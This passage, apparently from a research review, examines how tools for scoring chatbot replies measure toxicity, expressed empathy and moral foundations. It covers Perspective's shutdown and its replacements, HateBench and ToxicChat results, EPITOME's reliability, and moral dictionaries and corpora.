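The share of continuations that Perspective scored below 0.5 rose from 95.8% to 100%. However, the method steers GPT-2 away from language that is toxic according to Jigsaw's labels, and Perspective was trained on the same kind of labels. Any toxicity that both miss would remain in the text and still score below 0.5.

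Surana and colleagues also tried prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements that convey prejudice without slurs or swearing. The pass rate on these prompts was 98.5%. They reasonably interpret the drop as a weakness of DExperts, but the true rate could be well below 98.5% because Perspective is poor at detecting this kind of prejudice. Human ratings of a few hundred continuations would have helped to establish the true rate.

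### The shutdown and the alternatives

Perspective will stop working after 31 December 2026. Jigsaw says in its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* that AI has advanced and demand for a separate tool has fallen. It offers no help with moving to another service. Once Perspective closes, nobody will be able to use it to rescore old data and check a published result, or to score a new model for comparison with an old one.

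To preserve what they could of Perspective's scoring, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets through it between May and August 2026 and released scores for 5.9 million texts. The archive contains identifiers and scores but not the texts, which researchers have to get from the original datasets. Researchers can use the archive to test how closely a new classifier matches Perspective, but not to score new conversations. Because Perspective had no public version numbers, the date of each request is the only record of which version produced a score.

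The obvious free replacement is Detoxify, but it was trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it defines toxicity in much the same way. It handles seven languages. According to its documentation, it tends to score swearing as toxic "regardless of the tone or the intent of the author" and may be biased against vulnerable minorities. Its great advantage is that researchers can download it and keep the exact version they used.

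OpenAI's moderation endpoint, also free, sorts text into 13 categories such as harassment, violence and sexual content. None of these is the same as toxicity. The endpoint may flag an erotic story that a user asked for as sexual content, though the story is neither rude nor likely to make that user leave. Hartmann and colleagues also warn that the model behind the name "omni-moderation-latest" can change without notice. Researchers can reduce this risk by requesting a dated version, as *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) did. But OpenAI has already retired the endpoint's previous model, so a dated version may not stay available for long.

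Google Cloud's *Moderate text* looks like a natural successor to Perspective. Its "Toxic" category covers content that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable", which is nearly identical to Perspective's wording but omits the part about leaving a discussion. Scores from the two products may not be interchangeable.

Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are language models that check text against a written policy, and researchers can supply their own. Someone studying a companion app could define toxicity to include contempt and exclude friendly swearing. But this means two studies can use the same guard model with different definitions, and researchers rarely track versions of their prompts more carefully than Jigsaw tracked versions of Perspective. Surana and colleagues cite evidence that both models often fail to flag hate speech that uses metaphor.

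Many researchers now use a general LLM judge instead. In *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini agreed with human toxicity labels on social media posts at a kappa of 0.72, the best result among the detectors tested. For any tool, Hartmann and colleagues recommend using human labels where possible, choosing models with downloadable weights and clear version numbers, and fully disclosing any prompt.

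### How well detectors work on chatbot conversations

Domain shift was extreme on ToxicChat, Lin and colleagues' 2023 collection of messages to a chatbot, where Perspective's recall was 2.7%. OpenAI's moderation tool did little better, at 11.7%. This is probably because people on social media mostly state their views, while chatbot users ask questions and give instructions, so a toxic request can look like an ordinary task.

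The type of training data mattered more than the range of sources. Among the older datasets on which Lin and colleagues trained their own classifier, ConvAbuse, which contains abuse people directed at conversational systems, gave the highest F1 (51.6%). Combining six older datasets gave only 42.7%.

To save labour, Lin and colleagues also used Perspective to discard messages that scored below about 0.04, as these were almost certainly harmless. On their trial data, this removed around 60% of the messages and lost only 1 of 48 toxic ones. Perspective therefore missed about 2% of toxic messages at this threshold, compared with 97% at another. Its scores were still useful for judging which messages were worse, even though no threshold cleanly separated toxic messages from harmless ones. A researcher who applies a classifier to a new kind of text should use a labelled sample of that text to choose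 a new threshold before giving up on the tool.

ToxicChat labels what users typed. In the newer *HateBench*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on text that models wrote. They asked six language models for positive, neutral and negative statements about 34 identity groups, sometimes with prompts designed to defeat the models' safeguards. Three people labelled the 7,838 usable outputs for hate speech, and their agreement (alpha) was 0.846. F1 was 0.852 for OpenAI's moderation tool, 0.821 for Perspective, and 0.782 and 0.730 for the two versions of Detoxify. Most of the detectors did better on this text than on hate speech written by people.

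Perspective's results varied a lot between models, with an F1 of 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.621 on text from GPT-4. Swearing is a large part of the explanation. It appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless outputs, against 17% of GPT-3.5's, often in enthusiastic praise. Perspective correctly cleared 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts and only 46.3% of GPT-4's. (Hate speech is narrower than toxicity, so some of these false alarms may be on texts that were rude without being hateful.)

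An F1 of 0.821 also looks better than it would in everyday use, because 46% of the texts in this test were hateful. According to Shen and colleagues' figures, Perspective caught 87% of the hateful texts and wrongly flagged about 22% of the others. Apply those rates to 1,000 chatbot replies of which 30 are hateful:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 30 hateful replies | 26 | 4 |
| 970 harmless replies | 213 | 757 |

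Only 26 of the 239 flagged replies (11%) would be hateful. The real figure would probably be higher, since few ordinary replies are as hard to classify as emphatic statements about ethnic or sexual minorities. Still, precision on a balanced test should not be expected to carry over to a real chat log.

Becker and colleagues repeated the study in 2026. On the original texts, Perspective got almost the same F1 as before, 0.819, and Detoxify improved to 0.802 and 0.811. These figures are slightly too high because the original paper did not give its thresholds, so Becker and colleagues chose each detector's threshold using the same texts they tested it on.

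Their new samples illustrate how quickly such tests become outdated. GPT-4, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS produced no hate speech, even when given prompts meant to defeat their safeguards, while a small Mistral model produced 1,253 hateful texts. If a model writes nothing hateful in a test, its output can reveal a detector's false alarms but not whether the detector would catch actual hate speech. GPT-5-mini labelled most of the new samples, and OpenAI's moderation tool performed best on them. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because OpenAI developed both.

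Detectors also still wrongly flagged texts that mention identity terms. In one comparison on texts about gay people, Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts as hateful and wrongly flagged 508, a precision of about 15%. One sentence that detectors wrongly flagged began "Gay people are awesome". This pattern didn't appear with the original study's thresholds, so the new thresholds probably contributed. A threshold that gives the best overall F1 can still perform very badly for one group.

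Both HateBench studies use single answers to artificial prompts. These answers are much closer to generated dialogue than social media posts are, but they don't show how detectors handle insults that build up over several turns or replies that are hurtful only because of what the user has just said.

### Three replies that should worry a toxicity classifier's users

The sample exchange illustrates how detectors can go wrong. The predictions below are based on the detectors' documented behavior and are not actual scores.

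| Reply | Toxic by Perspective's definition? | Likely score |
|---|---|---|
| B: "You betrayed your sister. Family comes first." | Probably. It is harsh towards someone who is upset, who may well stop talking. | Fairly low, as it has no insults or swearing |
| D: "People from your background find rules hard, but you did wonderfully!" | Probably. It is disrespectful to a whole group, including the user. | Low, as the wording is polite and cheerful |
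| E: "Damn right you reported him. That was bloody brave." | No. It is warm praise. | Higher than B or D, because of the swearing |

If these predictions are right, ranking the replies by toxicity would put the kindest of the three at the top. Reply D is an especially hard case because it is a compliment that implies a negative stereotype, which Surana and colleagues list among the kinds of prejudice that escaped DExperts. Naming the group might raise D's score, but partly for the wrong reason, since detectors also react to identity words in harmless sentences.

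A researcher can test for these errors with little work by writing 20 or 30 replies like B, D and E that suit the study's topic, having several people label them, and running them through the detector before scoring the real data. If the detector rates friendly swearing as more toxic than polite contempt, the researcher needs a different tool or a more modest claim.

### When almost every reply scores near zero

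Well-behaved chatbots are hard to tell apart even with an accurate toxicity classifier. In Fang and colleagues' conversations between GPT-4 agents, the average Perspective score was 0.02 for both speakers, with a standard deviation of 0.03. This is a floor effect, in which nearly all the scores are so close to the bottom of the scale that differences are hard to detect. An agent that was slightly curt with poorer users and one that was gracious to everyone could both average 0.02.

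Averages also hide rare but severe failures. Imagine two chatbots that each write 1,000 replies. Every reply from the first scores 0.02 for toxicity. The second chatbot's replies score the same, except for five vicious ones that score 0.9. Its average is (995 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.9) / 1,000 = 0.024, only 0.004 higher than the first's, even though five users had a horrible experience.

Real conversations have a similar pattern. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz, 2024) found that most toxicity scores from OpenAI's moderation tool were close to 0, but a considerable number were close to 1. The study therefore used a rank-based test instead of the usual t-test, which suits more evenly spread data. For comparing chatbots, reporting the share of replies above a threshold and reading the highest-scoring replies is more informative than comparing averages.

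Those high scores need interpretation because users may have asked for toxic content. Schneider and colleagues read 500 conversations with high scores and found that users had mostly requested or provoked the toxic content. On all five platforms that Yan and colleagues studied, conversations with more toxic user messages also had more toxic replies, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.66. Grok, whose replies OpenAI's tool flagged most often, also had the highest share of flagged user messages. A fair comparison would give every chatbot the same messages, or at least compare replies to users who behaved similarly.

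## Expressed empathy: what is scored, and how reliably

Researchers who want to know whether a chatbot is kind usually measure expressed empathy, which is the concern, understanding or interest its words show. A low toxicity score shows at most that the chatbot wasn't nasty. Reply C in the sample exchange, which tells someone estranged from their sister about hotlines for reporting theft, isn't toxic, but it offers no comfort.

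### What counts as expressed empathy

*Measuring perceived empathy in dialogue systems* (Concannon and Tomalin, 2023) distinguishes a speaker's actual capacity for empathy from the empathy that other people perceive. The two can differ even in humans, since some psychopaths are good at seeming empathetic. Asking a chatbot whether it feels empathy doesn't help, because it may have been trained to say yes. By scoring only the words, a researcher can compare a chatbot with a human counsellor without settling whether the chatbot feels anything.

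Sympathy is harder to separate, because scholars disagree about whether empathy includes it. Concannon and Tomalin quote a definition by the psychologist Daniel Batson and colleagues in which empathic concern includes sympathy, compassion and sadness. In another definition, which Mohammadreza Hojat developed for medicine, empathy is mainly understanding the patient, as distinct from sympathising. "I'm so sorry" is therefore a good example of empathy under Batson's definition but a poor one under Hojat's. Because of this disagreement, many researchers score concern (the affective part) and understanding (the cognitive part) separately.

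Politeness can look like empathy. In January 2023, Concannon and Tomalin told two voice assistants, "I'm feeling anxious". Alexa said it was sorry that the user was going through this and suggested taking a break. Cortana replied, "Sorry, I'm not able to help with that". Both apologised, but Cortana apologised for being unable to help and didn't acknowledge the user's anxiety.

Agreement is also distinct from empathy. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (Hou, Daumé and Rudinger, 2026) studies a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. In one of its examples, a commenter blames the poster but still writes, "You shouldn't have to change your name if you don't want to." Reply E, by contrast, agrees wholeheartedly with the user but ignores the loss of the sister.

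When two people labelled a sample of these comments, they disagreed mainly over empathy for someone else in the story. A reply such as "Your sister must be terrified of losing her job" shows understanding of the sister rather than the person telling the story. As when measuring regard, researchers have to specify whose experience they mean.

Finally, expressed empathy is a property of the reply and is distinct from whether the reader feels understood. A reader may feel understood by a clumsy reply but not by a well-meant one.

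### How EPITOME scores a reply

*A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) presents EPITOME, a scoring scheme developed with clinical psychologists and used in many later studies. It has three parts, each scored 0 (absent), 1 (weak) or 2 (strong). The paper's example replies all answer the post "I am about to have an anxiety attack".

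| Part | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions: warmth, compassion or concern | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretations: an understanding of the person's feelings or experiences | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Explorations: interest in feelings or experiences the person hasn't mentioned | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

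Of the three parts, emotional reactions are affective and the other two are cognitive. To get a strong score, a reply mostly has to be specific, usually by naming a feeling. Describing a similar experience of one's own also counts as a strong interpretation. Replies that contain only advice, facts or abuse get 0 on all three parts.

Here is how three of the sample replies score under these definitions:

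| Reply | Emotional reactions | Interpretations | Explorations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "I'm so sorry. That sounds lonely, and it hurts to lose her over this." | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| C: "Many companies have a hotline for reporting theft." | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E: "Damn right you reported him. That was bloody brave." | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Reply A expresses sorrow and names the user's loneliness, but contains no question. Reply E is warm but doesn't name an emotion. A generous rater might give it 1 for interpretations because "brave" hints that reporting the boss was hard. Reply C scores zero, but it would suit someone who had asked how to report a theft. A score of 6 isn't the ideal either, because a friend who expressed sorrow, named a feeling and asked a searching question in every message would be exhausting.

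### The data and the classifier

To train a classifier, Sharma and colleagues took posts and replies from TalkLife, a peer-support network, and from 55 mental health forums on Reddit. Eight freelancers, trained through phone calls and practice posts, labelled 10,143 post-reply pairs and highlighted the words that justified each label. The average kappa between them was 0.69, somewhat higher than the values of about 0.60 that earlier studies reported for face-to-face therapy.

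Some levels were rare. Only 609 replies (6%) contained a strong emotional reaction, and only 293 (3%) a weak interpretation, so a classifier has few examples of either to learn from.

The classifier uses two copies of RoBERTa, a language model closely related to BERT. One processes the person's post and the other the reply. A further layer combines their outputs, so the post can affect the reply's score. Sharma and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each part of EPITOME.

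On Reddit, the EPITOME classifier's accuracy was 79% for emotional reactions, 84% for interpretations and 93% for explorations. These figures are less impressive than they look, because a simpler model in the same comparison got 86% on explorations, apparently by answering 0 every time. That model's macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three levels, was only 31% on explorations. The EPITOME classifier's macro-F1 was 74% for emotional reactions, 63% for interpretations and 73% for explorations.

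The classifier also made little use of the post. When Sharma and colleagues removed it, accuracy on Reddit fell by less than one percentage point on every part, although macro-F1 for explorations dropped by eight points. So a reply might score well even if it doesn't fit the post, such as "That sounds lonely" in answer to a complaint about too many visitors.

Some of the classifier's errors are likely to matter for chatbots. It sometimes missed a brief "Sorry to hear that!" before a long set of instructions, a common format for chatbot replies. It also mislabeled the stock phrase "You are not alone" as a strong interpretation and offers to talk as explorations.

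Some evidence suggests that the scores predict the reactions they should. Sharma and colleagues ran the classifier on 235,000 TalkLife exchanges and found that strongly empathetic replies got 45% more likes than replies without empathy. Strong explorations got 44% fewer likes but 47% more answers, probably because people tend to answer a question rather than like it. These are correlations, so something else about the replies may explain the likes.

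Researchers can also use EPITOME's definitions without its classifier. *Multi-dimensional Evaluation of Empathetic Dialog Responses* (2024) includes prompts for a language model to act as a crowdworker and judge, given a definition and a dialogue, how far a reply fits the definition. Hou and colleagues rewrote two of the questions for Reddit comments and had GPT-4o-mini answer them, merging weak and strong into a single "present" label. Measured against their own labels on 200 comments, the model's F1 was 0.73 for emotional reactions, about a third of which it missed, and 0.92 for interpretations. The F1 for interpretations is high, but it might have been different with another person's labels, because two human raters had a kappa of only 0.46 on that question in an earlier trial on 40 comments.

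### Tools that share a name but not a definition

Some empathy tools learn from reactions to news stories instead of replies to a person. In the best-known dataset of this kind, people read upsetting articles, wrote about their reactions and rated their own feelings on a psychological scale. *The Language of Situational Empathy* takes a similar approach with 4,000 written reactions to stories. A model trained on self-ratings like these predicts how much concern the writer felt, whereas EPITOME's labels describe what a reader can find in the text. Someone who is deeply moved may write only "I don't know what to say", which EPITOME would score low. The mismatch is worse with a chatbot, because a model trained on self-ratings would estimate what a human author of the same words would have reported feeling, even though no human wrote them.

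Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, tested whether such differences matter in practice. They took 18 empathy-related tasks from nine datasets, including EPITOME and the news reactions. For each of the 306 ordered pairs of tasks, they trained a model on the first task and then the second, and compared it with a model trained only on the second. If two tasks measured much the same thing, training on one should have helped with the other. Significant improvements were rare, and significant losses were much more common. Training on another task first did not significantly improve results on any of EPITOME's three tasks.

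How detailed each task's definition was, and how directly its labels matched that definition, predicted these results better than how similar the texts were. Two of the authors rated the detail and the match themselves, and the data source also mattered, so definitions are probably not the whole explanation. Still, a high score from one empathy tool is weak evidence that another would give one too.

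Papers also label the two halves of empathy differently. Sharma and colleagues treat emotional reactions as the emotional half. Malik and colleagues call all three EPITOME scores, including emotional reactions, "cognitive" and use "affective" for a model's ability to identify the user's emotion. "Cognitive empathy" therefore means different things in the two papers.

### How well experts, crowdworkers and language models agree

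The most informative study of agreement is by Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. They used 200 conversations in which one person shared a problem and another offered support, with 50 for each of four scoring schemes:

- EPITOME has its three parts.
- Empathetic Dialogues has one question about empathy, one about relevance and one about fluency.
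- Perceived Empathy has nine questions, such as whether a reply would make the person feel validated.
- Lend an Ear has six, including whether the supporter dismissed the person's emotions.

Three experts, a varying number of crowdworkers and three language models rated the conversations. The main results for language models come from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a weighted kappa, in which the penalty for a disagreement grows with the square of its size. On EPITOME's scale, a disagreement between 0 and 2 carries four times the penalty of one between 1 and 2.

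Across the 21 questions, the median weighted kappa was 0.58 between experts, 0.60 between the experts and the model, and 0.33 between the experts and the crowdworkers. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for the crowdworkers, but 0.33 matches its detailed results.)

Kumar and colleagues compared individual experts with each other, but they compared the model with the median rating of all three. A median is less erratic than one person's rating, so the model's slight lead over the experts doesn't show that it was better than they were. The crowdworkers were also compared with the median, so the model's lead over them is more convincing.

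The results for EPITOME varied a lot between its parts:

| Part | Between experts | Experts and model | Experts and crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reactions | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Interpretations | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Explorations | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.51 |

Experts agreed well on explorations, probably because questions are easy to spot. On interpretations, which require judging whether the supporter has understood, agreement was 0.62 for one pair of experts and below 0.3 for the other two pairs, so one expert apparently read the rating question differently from the other two. The experts had little or no training in the schemes, and Kumar and colleagues expect that training would improve their agreement.

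The ratings in the crowdworker column came from freelancers trained by Sharma's team, so they are the kind of labels the EPITOME classifier learned to reproduce. The freelancers found strong interpretations in 50% of the conversations, while the experts found them in only 20%. Even a classifier that reproduced the freelancers' ratings perfectly would therefore overstate understanding by the experts' standard.

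Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. In 48% of the conversations that the experts considered dismissive, at least one crowdworker thought the supporter had validated the person's emotions or shown understanding. Kumar and colleagues suggest that crowdworkers may give credit for good intentions.

The model was seriously weak at judging whether a supporter dismissed someone's emotions. Its weighted kappa with the experts was only 0.17, while the median between experts was 0.49. One remark the experts found dismissive began "Yea, we all wish things were different". This weakness makes the model a poor choice for monitoring a companion app, even though it can recognise comfort.

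Kumar and colleagues also checked whether the questions within a scheme gave different information. They used the variance inflation factor, which depends on how well the other questions predict the answers to a given one:

variance inflation factor = 1 / (1 − R²)

Here R² is the share of the variation in one question's ratings that ratings on the other questions can predict. A factor above 10 means this share is over 90%. For the experts' ratings, the factor exceeded 10 on eight of the nine Perceived Empathy questions and on all three from Empathetic Dialogues. An expert who thought a reply would make someone feel accepted nearly always thought it would make them feel validated too, so the nine scores may reflect little more than one overall impression. The overlap in Empathetic Dialogues is more troubling, because two of its questions are about relevance and fluency, and a fluent, relevant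 reply can be cold. Kumar and colleagues report no such problem for EPITOME.

### Whether the recipient felt understood

The experts, crowdworkers and models all judged empathy from outside the conversation. *Machine and Human Understanding of Empathy in Online Peer Support* (Syed, Iftikhar and colleagues, 2024) includes feedback from the people seeking help. The study covered 100 text sessions in which trainee supporters practised on each other, discussing real problems. In 85 of the sessions, the person with the problem reported feeling "heard and understood". Yet the EPITOME classifier gave the sessions an average total of only 1.69 out of 6.

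Part of the gap comes from averaging. A session had about 33 exchanges, and even an attentive supporter spends many of them on practical matters, so a good session can have a low average score.

The classifier also made mistakes in scoring interpretations. On a sample of 100 exchanges, the kappa between two researchers was 0.67, but the classifier's kappas with them were 0.27 and 0.18. It sometimes gave full marks to replies as short as "haha" or "absolutely".

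Some of the gap would remain even with a perfect classifier. Average exploration scores were higher in sessions where people did not feel understood (0.95) than in those where they did (0.66). A few participants complained about too many questions, although supporters may have asked more when a conversation was already going badly. Either way, adding explorations to a total empathy score would have raised the scores of some less successful sessions.

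For six of the Perceived Empathy questions, Kumar and colleagues had ratings from the people who received the replies. Crowdworkers agreed with these recipients more than experts did (median weighted kappa of 0.33 versus 0.11). The crowdworkers may have understood the recipients better, or both crowdworkers and recipients may have rated generously. Experts are the better standard for whether a reply meets a definition of empathy, but researchers have to ask users to find out whether they feel understood.

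### Testing the tools on replies that models wrote

Much of this evidence comes from conversations between people, but *Detection ≠ Reliable Control* (Jisun, 2026) tested empathy tools on replies from three small language models (Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5). The models answered emotional prompts, in which people described their troubles, and neutral ones, such as factual questions. Any working empathy score should be higher for the replies to emotional prompts. This kind of test is called a positive control, and it checks whether an instrument can detect a difference that ought to be there.

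The table gives the difference between the two sets of replies as Cohen's d, the gap between their averages in standard deviations. A d of 0 means no difference, and above 2 the two sets barely overlap.

| Tool | Affective score | Cognitive score |
|---|---|---|
| EPITOME classifier, retrained on the Reddit data | 3.1 to 4.8 | Llama 0.62, Gemma 0.67, Qwen 0.00 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 3.7 to 4.3 | 2.7 to 3.3 |
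| Moonshot model as judge | 3.0 to 3.3 | Llama −0.06, Gemma 1.53, Qwen 0.36 |

All three tools easily detected the difference in concern. Only GPT-4o consistently detected a difference in understanding, and it is unclear from the numbers alone whether it recognised understanding or rated warm replies higher on everything. Agreement between the two judges (alpha) was 0.70 to 0.84 for the affective score, but only −0.02 to 0.44 for the cognitive one.

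The classifier's cognitive score, which is based on interpretations, works more like a yes-or-no answer than a three-point scale. On 617 test items from Reddit, it never predicted the middle level (1), although 23 of the items had that label. Its accuracy was still 82% because the middle level is so rare. Syed and colleagues also found that the classifier never gave a 1 for interpretations or explorations in their sessions.

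A positive control with emotional and factual prompts is also quite easy to pass. For a harder test, Jisun wrote 16 pairs of replies with identical warm openings and endings. In the middle, one reply named the person's specific experience and the other gave a generic acknowledgement. The classifier gave the specific reply a higher cognitive score in 11 pairs, and the average difference of 0.12 on the two-point range was not statistically significant. Sixteen pairs are too few to prove that the classifier can't detect such differences, but the result gives researchers no good reason to trust it to detect them.

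For this reason, an unchanged score doesn't prove that nothing changed. Jisun adjusted the models' internal activity as they wrote to try to make their replies more understanding. The wording changed a lot, but the classifier's cognitive score stayed flat. The classifier may be too coarse to detect a small improvement, so Jisun calls the effect unmeasurable rather than absent. Similarly, if two chatbots have the same average interpretation score, one may still be noticeably more understanding than the other.

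An increase is more informative, because the tool must have responded to something. A similar adjustment aimed at warmth raised Qwen's affective score by 0.29, about a quarter of the gap between its replies to neutral and emotional prompts. The replies may have become more caring, or just more emotional in their wording. Jisun asked six untrained volunteers to help determine which, but they did poorly on the positive control, a set of test pairs written to differ in warmth. They picked the warmer reply only 23 times out of 42, which is close to guessing.

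### Longer replies, higher scores

Length can also distort empathy ratings. In another of Jisun's experiments, blocking a pattern in Gemma's internal activity associated with understanding shortened its replies from about 100 words to 66. GPT-4o's rating of their cognitive empathy fell by 0.40 on a scale from 1 to 7. After adjusting for length and for differences between prompts, the fall was 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero.

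GPT-4o's rating rose by about 0.0067 points per extra word. If that rate held for longer replies, a chatbot that wrote 150 more words than its rival would gain:

150 × 0.0067 ≈ 1 point

A difference of one point on a seven-point scale could easily decide which chatbot looks more empathetic. The gain from longer replies may partly reflect real empathy, because a longer reply has room to name more feelings and ask more questions. Adjusting scores for length may therefore remove some real empathy along with the effect of padding. Researchers can report results with and without the adjustment, or give all the chatbots the same word limit.

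Like Perspective, the EPITOME classifier scores only the start of a long text. In Jisun's version, the limit is 64 tokens, or roughly 50 words. It would count a line of sympathy at the start of a chatbot's reply but miss a question about how the person was coping if advice pushed that question past the limit. Researchers who split replies to avoid this have to decide how to combine the scores.

### Comparing empathy across users

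These weaknesses are a particular problem when researchers look for unfair treatment, because the differences between groups can be small. Malik and colleagues scored the replies in their persona study with EPITOME. When the prompt said only that the user was 55 or older, Llama 3's exploration score was 0.67 lower than when the prompt gave no personal details. When prompts also described the user's gender and culture, being 55 or older lowered the score by only 0.003, so a test that varied age alone would have found a much larger bias.

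The low scores for users from Confucian cultures are also hard to interpret. "Filial" and "piety" were among the words that most distinguished Llama's replies to these users. Malik and colleagues plausibly argue that the models dwelt on culture at the expense of emotional depth. But EPITOME's labels come from English-language support forums, and they favour replies that name feelings. If a chatbot told the person who reported their sister's boss, "You were caught between honesty and loyalty to your family", the reply might show real understanding yet score lower than "That sounds lonely". Having people from these cultures rate a sample of the replies would help show whether the chatbot or the scoring was at fault.

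## Moral foundations: detecting which values a text appeals to

A sympathetic reply can also pass moral judgment. Moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Jonathan Haidt and Craig Joseph set out in 2004, sorts such judgments by the concern behind them. The theory holds that people judge right and wrong largely by intuition, and that all cultures share the same few kinds of intuition but weigh them differently. The original version has five foundations, each paired with its opposite. The examples are invented remarks to the person who reported their sister's boss.

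| Foundation | Opposite | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Care | Harm | "Think how scared his staff must have been." |
| Fairness | Cheating | "He was taking money that other people earned." |
| Loyalty | Betrayal | "You should have stood by your sister." |
| Authority | Subversion | "It wasn't your place to go over his head." |
| Sanctity (or purity) | Degradation | "I'd feel dirty working for a thief." |

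In US surveys, liberals put the most weight on care and fairness, while conservatives weigh all five moral foundations more evenly. This finding made the theory popular for studying political text.

### Revisions and criticisms

Later versions of the list added liberty, and a 2023 revision split fairness into equality (equal treatment and outcomes) and proportionality (rewards that match effort or talent). *The Moral Foundations Reddit Corpus* (Trager, Ziabari and colleagues, 2022) follows the 2023 revision and has six foundations. Other datasets also have six, but they keep fairness as one foundation and add liberty, so their scores aren't directly comparable with those from the Reddit corpus.

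Some psychologists doubt that the foundations are separate. Kurt Gray argues that all moral judgments rest on perceived harm, so people condemn disloyalty because they think it hurts someone. Others think the list is incomplete. Oliver Scott Curry, who sees morality as a set of rules for cooperation, objects that it has no separate place for bravery, respect for property or duties to family. By Curry's account, "Family comes first" in Reply B is about kinship rather than loyalty to a group.

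Labelled data give some support to the criticism that the foundations are incomplete. Trager and colleagues let annotators mark "thin morality", a moral judgment that doesn't clearly draw on any foundation, such as simply calling something wrong. By majority vote, 2,414 Reddit comments got this label, more than for any single foundation (care was closest, with 2,032). A low score on every foundation therefore doesn't show that a text is free of moral judgment. The labels can still be useful, because a researcher can report that a chatbot often appeals to loyalty without believing that loyalty is a basic part of the human mind.

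### Wording, verdicts and questionnaire answers

A text's moral language is the set of values it mentions or appeals to, and its verdict is the judgment it expresses about who or what is right or wrong. Two of the sample replies, and a new one that mentions loyalty only to reject it, show that a text's moral language does not always indicate its verdict.

| Reply | Values in the wording | Position on those values | Verdict on reporting the boss |
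|---|---|---|---|
| A: "I'm so sorry. That sounds lonely, and it hurts to lose her over this." | Care, through sympathy | None stated | None |
| B: "You betrayed your sister. Family comes first." | Loyalty | Upholds it | Wrong |
| New: "Family loyalty is no reason to keep quiet about theft." | Loyalty, fairness | Puts fairness above loyalty | Right |

Within a single dispute, commenters who reach different verdicts tend to appeal to different values. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Moral Dimensions in Social Media with Mformer*, analysed a Reddit thread about someone who had invited atheist friends to the wedding party but not the church ceremony. The odds of an appeal to care were about 1.6 times as high in comments that cleared the poster as in those that blamed them, while the odds of an appeal to fairness were 2.5 times as high in the comments that blamed them. These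 are only tendencies, and people on either side could appeal to either value, so a researcher can't determine which side a comment took by counting its fairness language.

Researchers often try to learn a model's values by giving it a questionnaire designed for people, with items such as "It can never be right to kill a human being." Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, checked whether the answers predict behaviour. They gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to 17 models, then asked the models for advice on realistic dilemmas, including whether to report a colleague's underperformance. GPT-4o judged which values the advice upheld. The correlations between how strongly models endorsed a value on the questionnaire and how much they upheld it in their advice were weak or negative. Many models also changed their answers when the response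 options appeared in reverse order.

The moral wording of a question can also affect a model's verdict, but not consistently. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) reports that the values highlighted in a dilemma swayed models' decisions differently from one language to another. So researchers have to score a chatbot's replies to find out which values they appeal to, rather than infer this from the wording of the question.

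### Moral dictionaries

The oldest tools are lexicons. The Moral Foundations Dictionary lists nearly 600 words, each assigned to a foundation. A program counts the matches for each foundation and usually divides by the length of the text. Suppose a dictionary lists "betrayed", "family" and "loyalty" under loyalty, "theft" under fairness and "hurts" under care. The three replies would score as follows:

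- Reply A has 1 care word out of 14, for a care score of 0.07.
- Reply B has 2 loyalty words out of 7, for a loyalty score of 0.29.
- The new reply has 2 loyalty words and 1 fairness word out of 10, for scores of 0.20 and 0.10.

By these scores, the new reply is mainly about loyalty, though its point is that loyalty doesn't matter here.

Some dictionaries record whether a word names a virtue ("loyalty") or a vice ("betrayed"), but that doesn't show whether a reply upholds or rejects the value. Reply B uses a vice word to uphold loyalty, and the new reply uses a virtue word to reject it.

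A second version of the dictionary has over 2,000 words. The extended Moral Foundations Dictionary (eMFD) has about 3,200 words and works differently. Its developers asked crowd workers to highlight passages in news articles that expressed a particular moral foundation. Each word has a weight between 0 and 1 for every foundation, so one word can count a little towards several. To score a text, a program adds up the weights for each foundation and divides by the number of words it found in the dictionary.

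These dictionaries are meant to measure the same thing but share few words. Nguyen and colleagues found that 89.5% of eMFD's words appear in neither of the other two. Those two share 281 words, less than half of the shorter list. Some entries also reflect stereotypes. The second version, for example, counts "father" towards authority and "mother" towards care, so Reddit posts that mention a mother score higher for care regardless of what they say about her.

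As with sentiment, the choice of tool can change a study's findings. An earlier study applied the second dictionary to Reddit posts about personal conflicts and found that every foundation except fairness was prominent in conflicts involving family and marriage. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated the analysis with their own classifier, Mformer, only loyalty was prominent. Results also changed for most of the study's 47 topics.

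### The corpora that classifiers learn from

Most moral classifiers learn from two collections. The Moral Foundations Twitter Corpus contains 35,108 tweets on seven topics, including Black Lives Matter, the 2016 US election and Hurricane Sandy. At least three of 23 trained annotators labelled each tweet for the virtue and vice of every foundation, or as non-moral. *Learning Moral Diversity* (2026) reports low to moderate agreement among annotators (alpha), lowest for authority, loyalty and purity.

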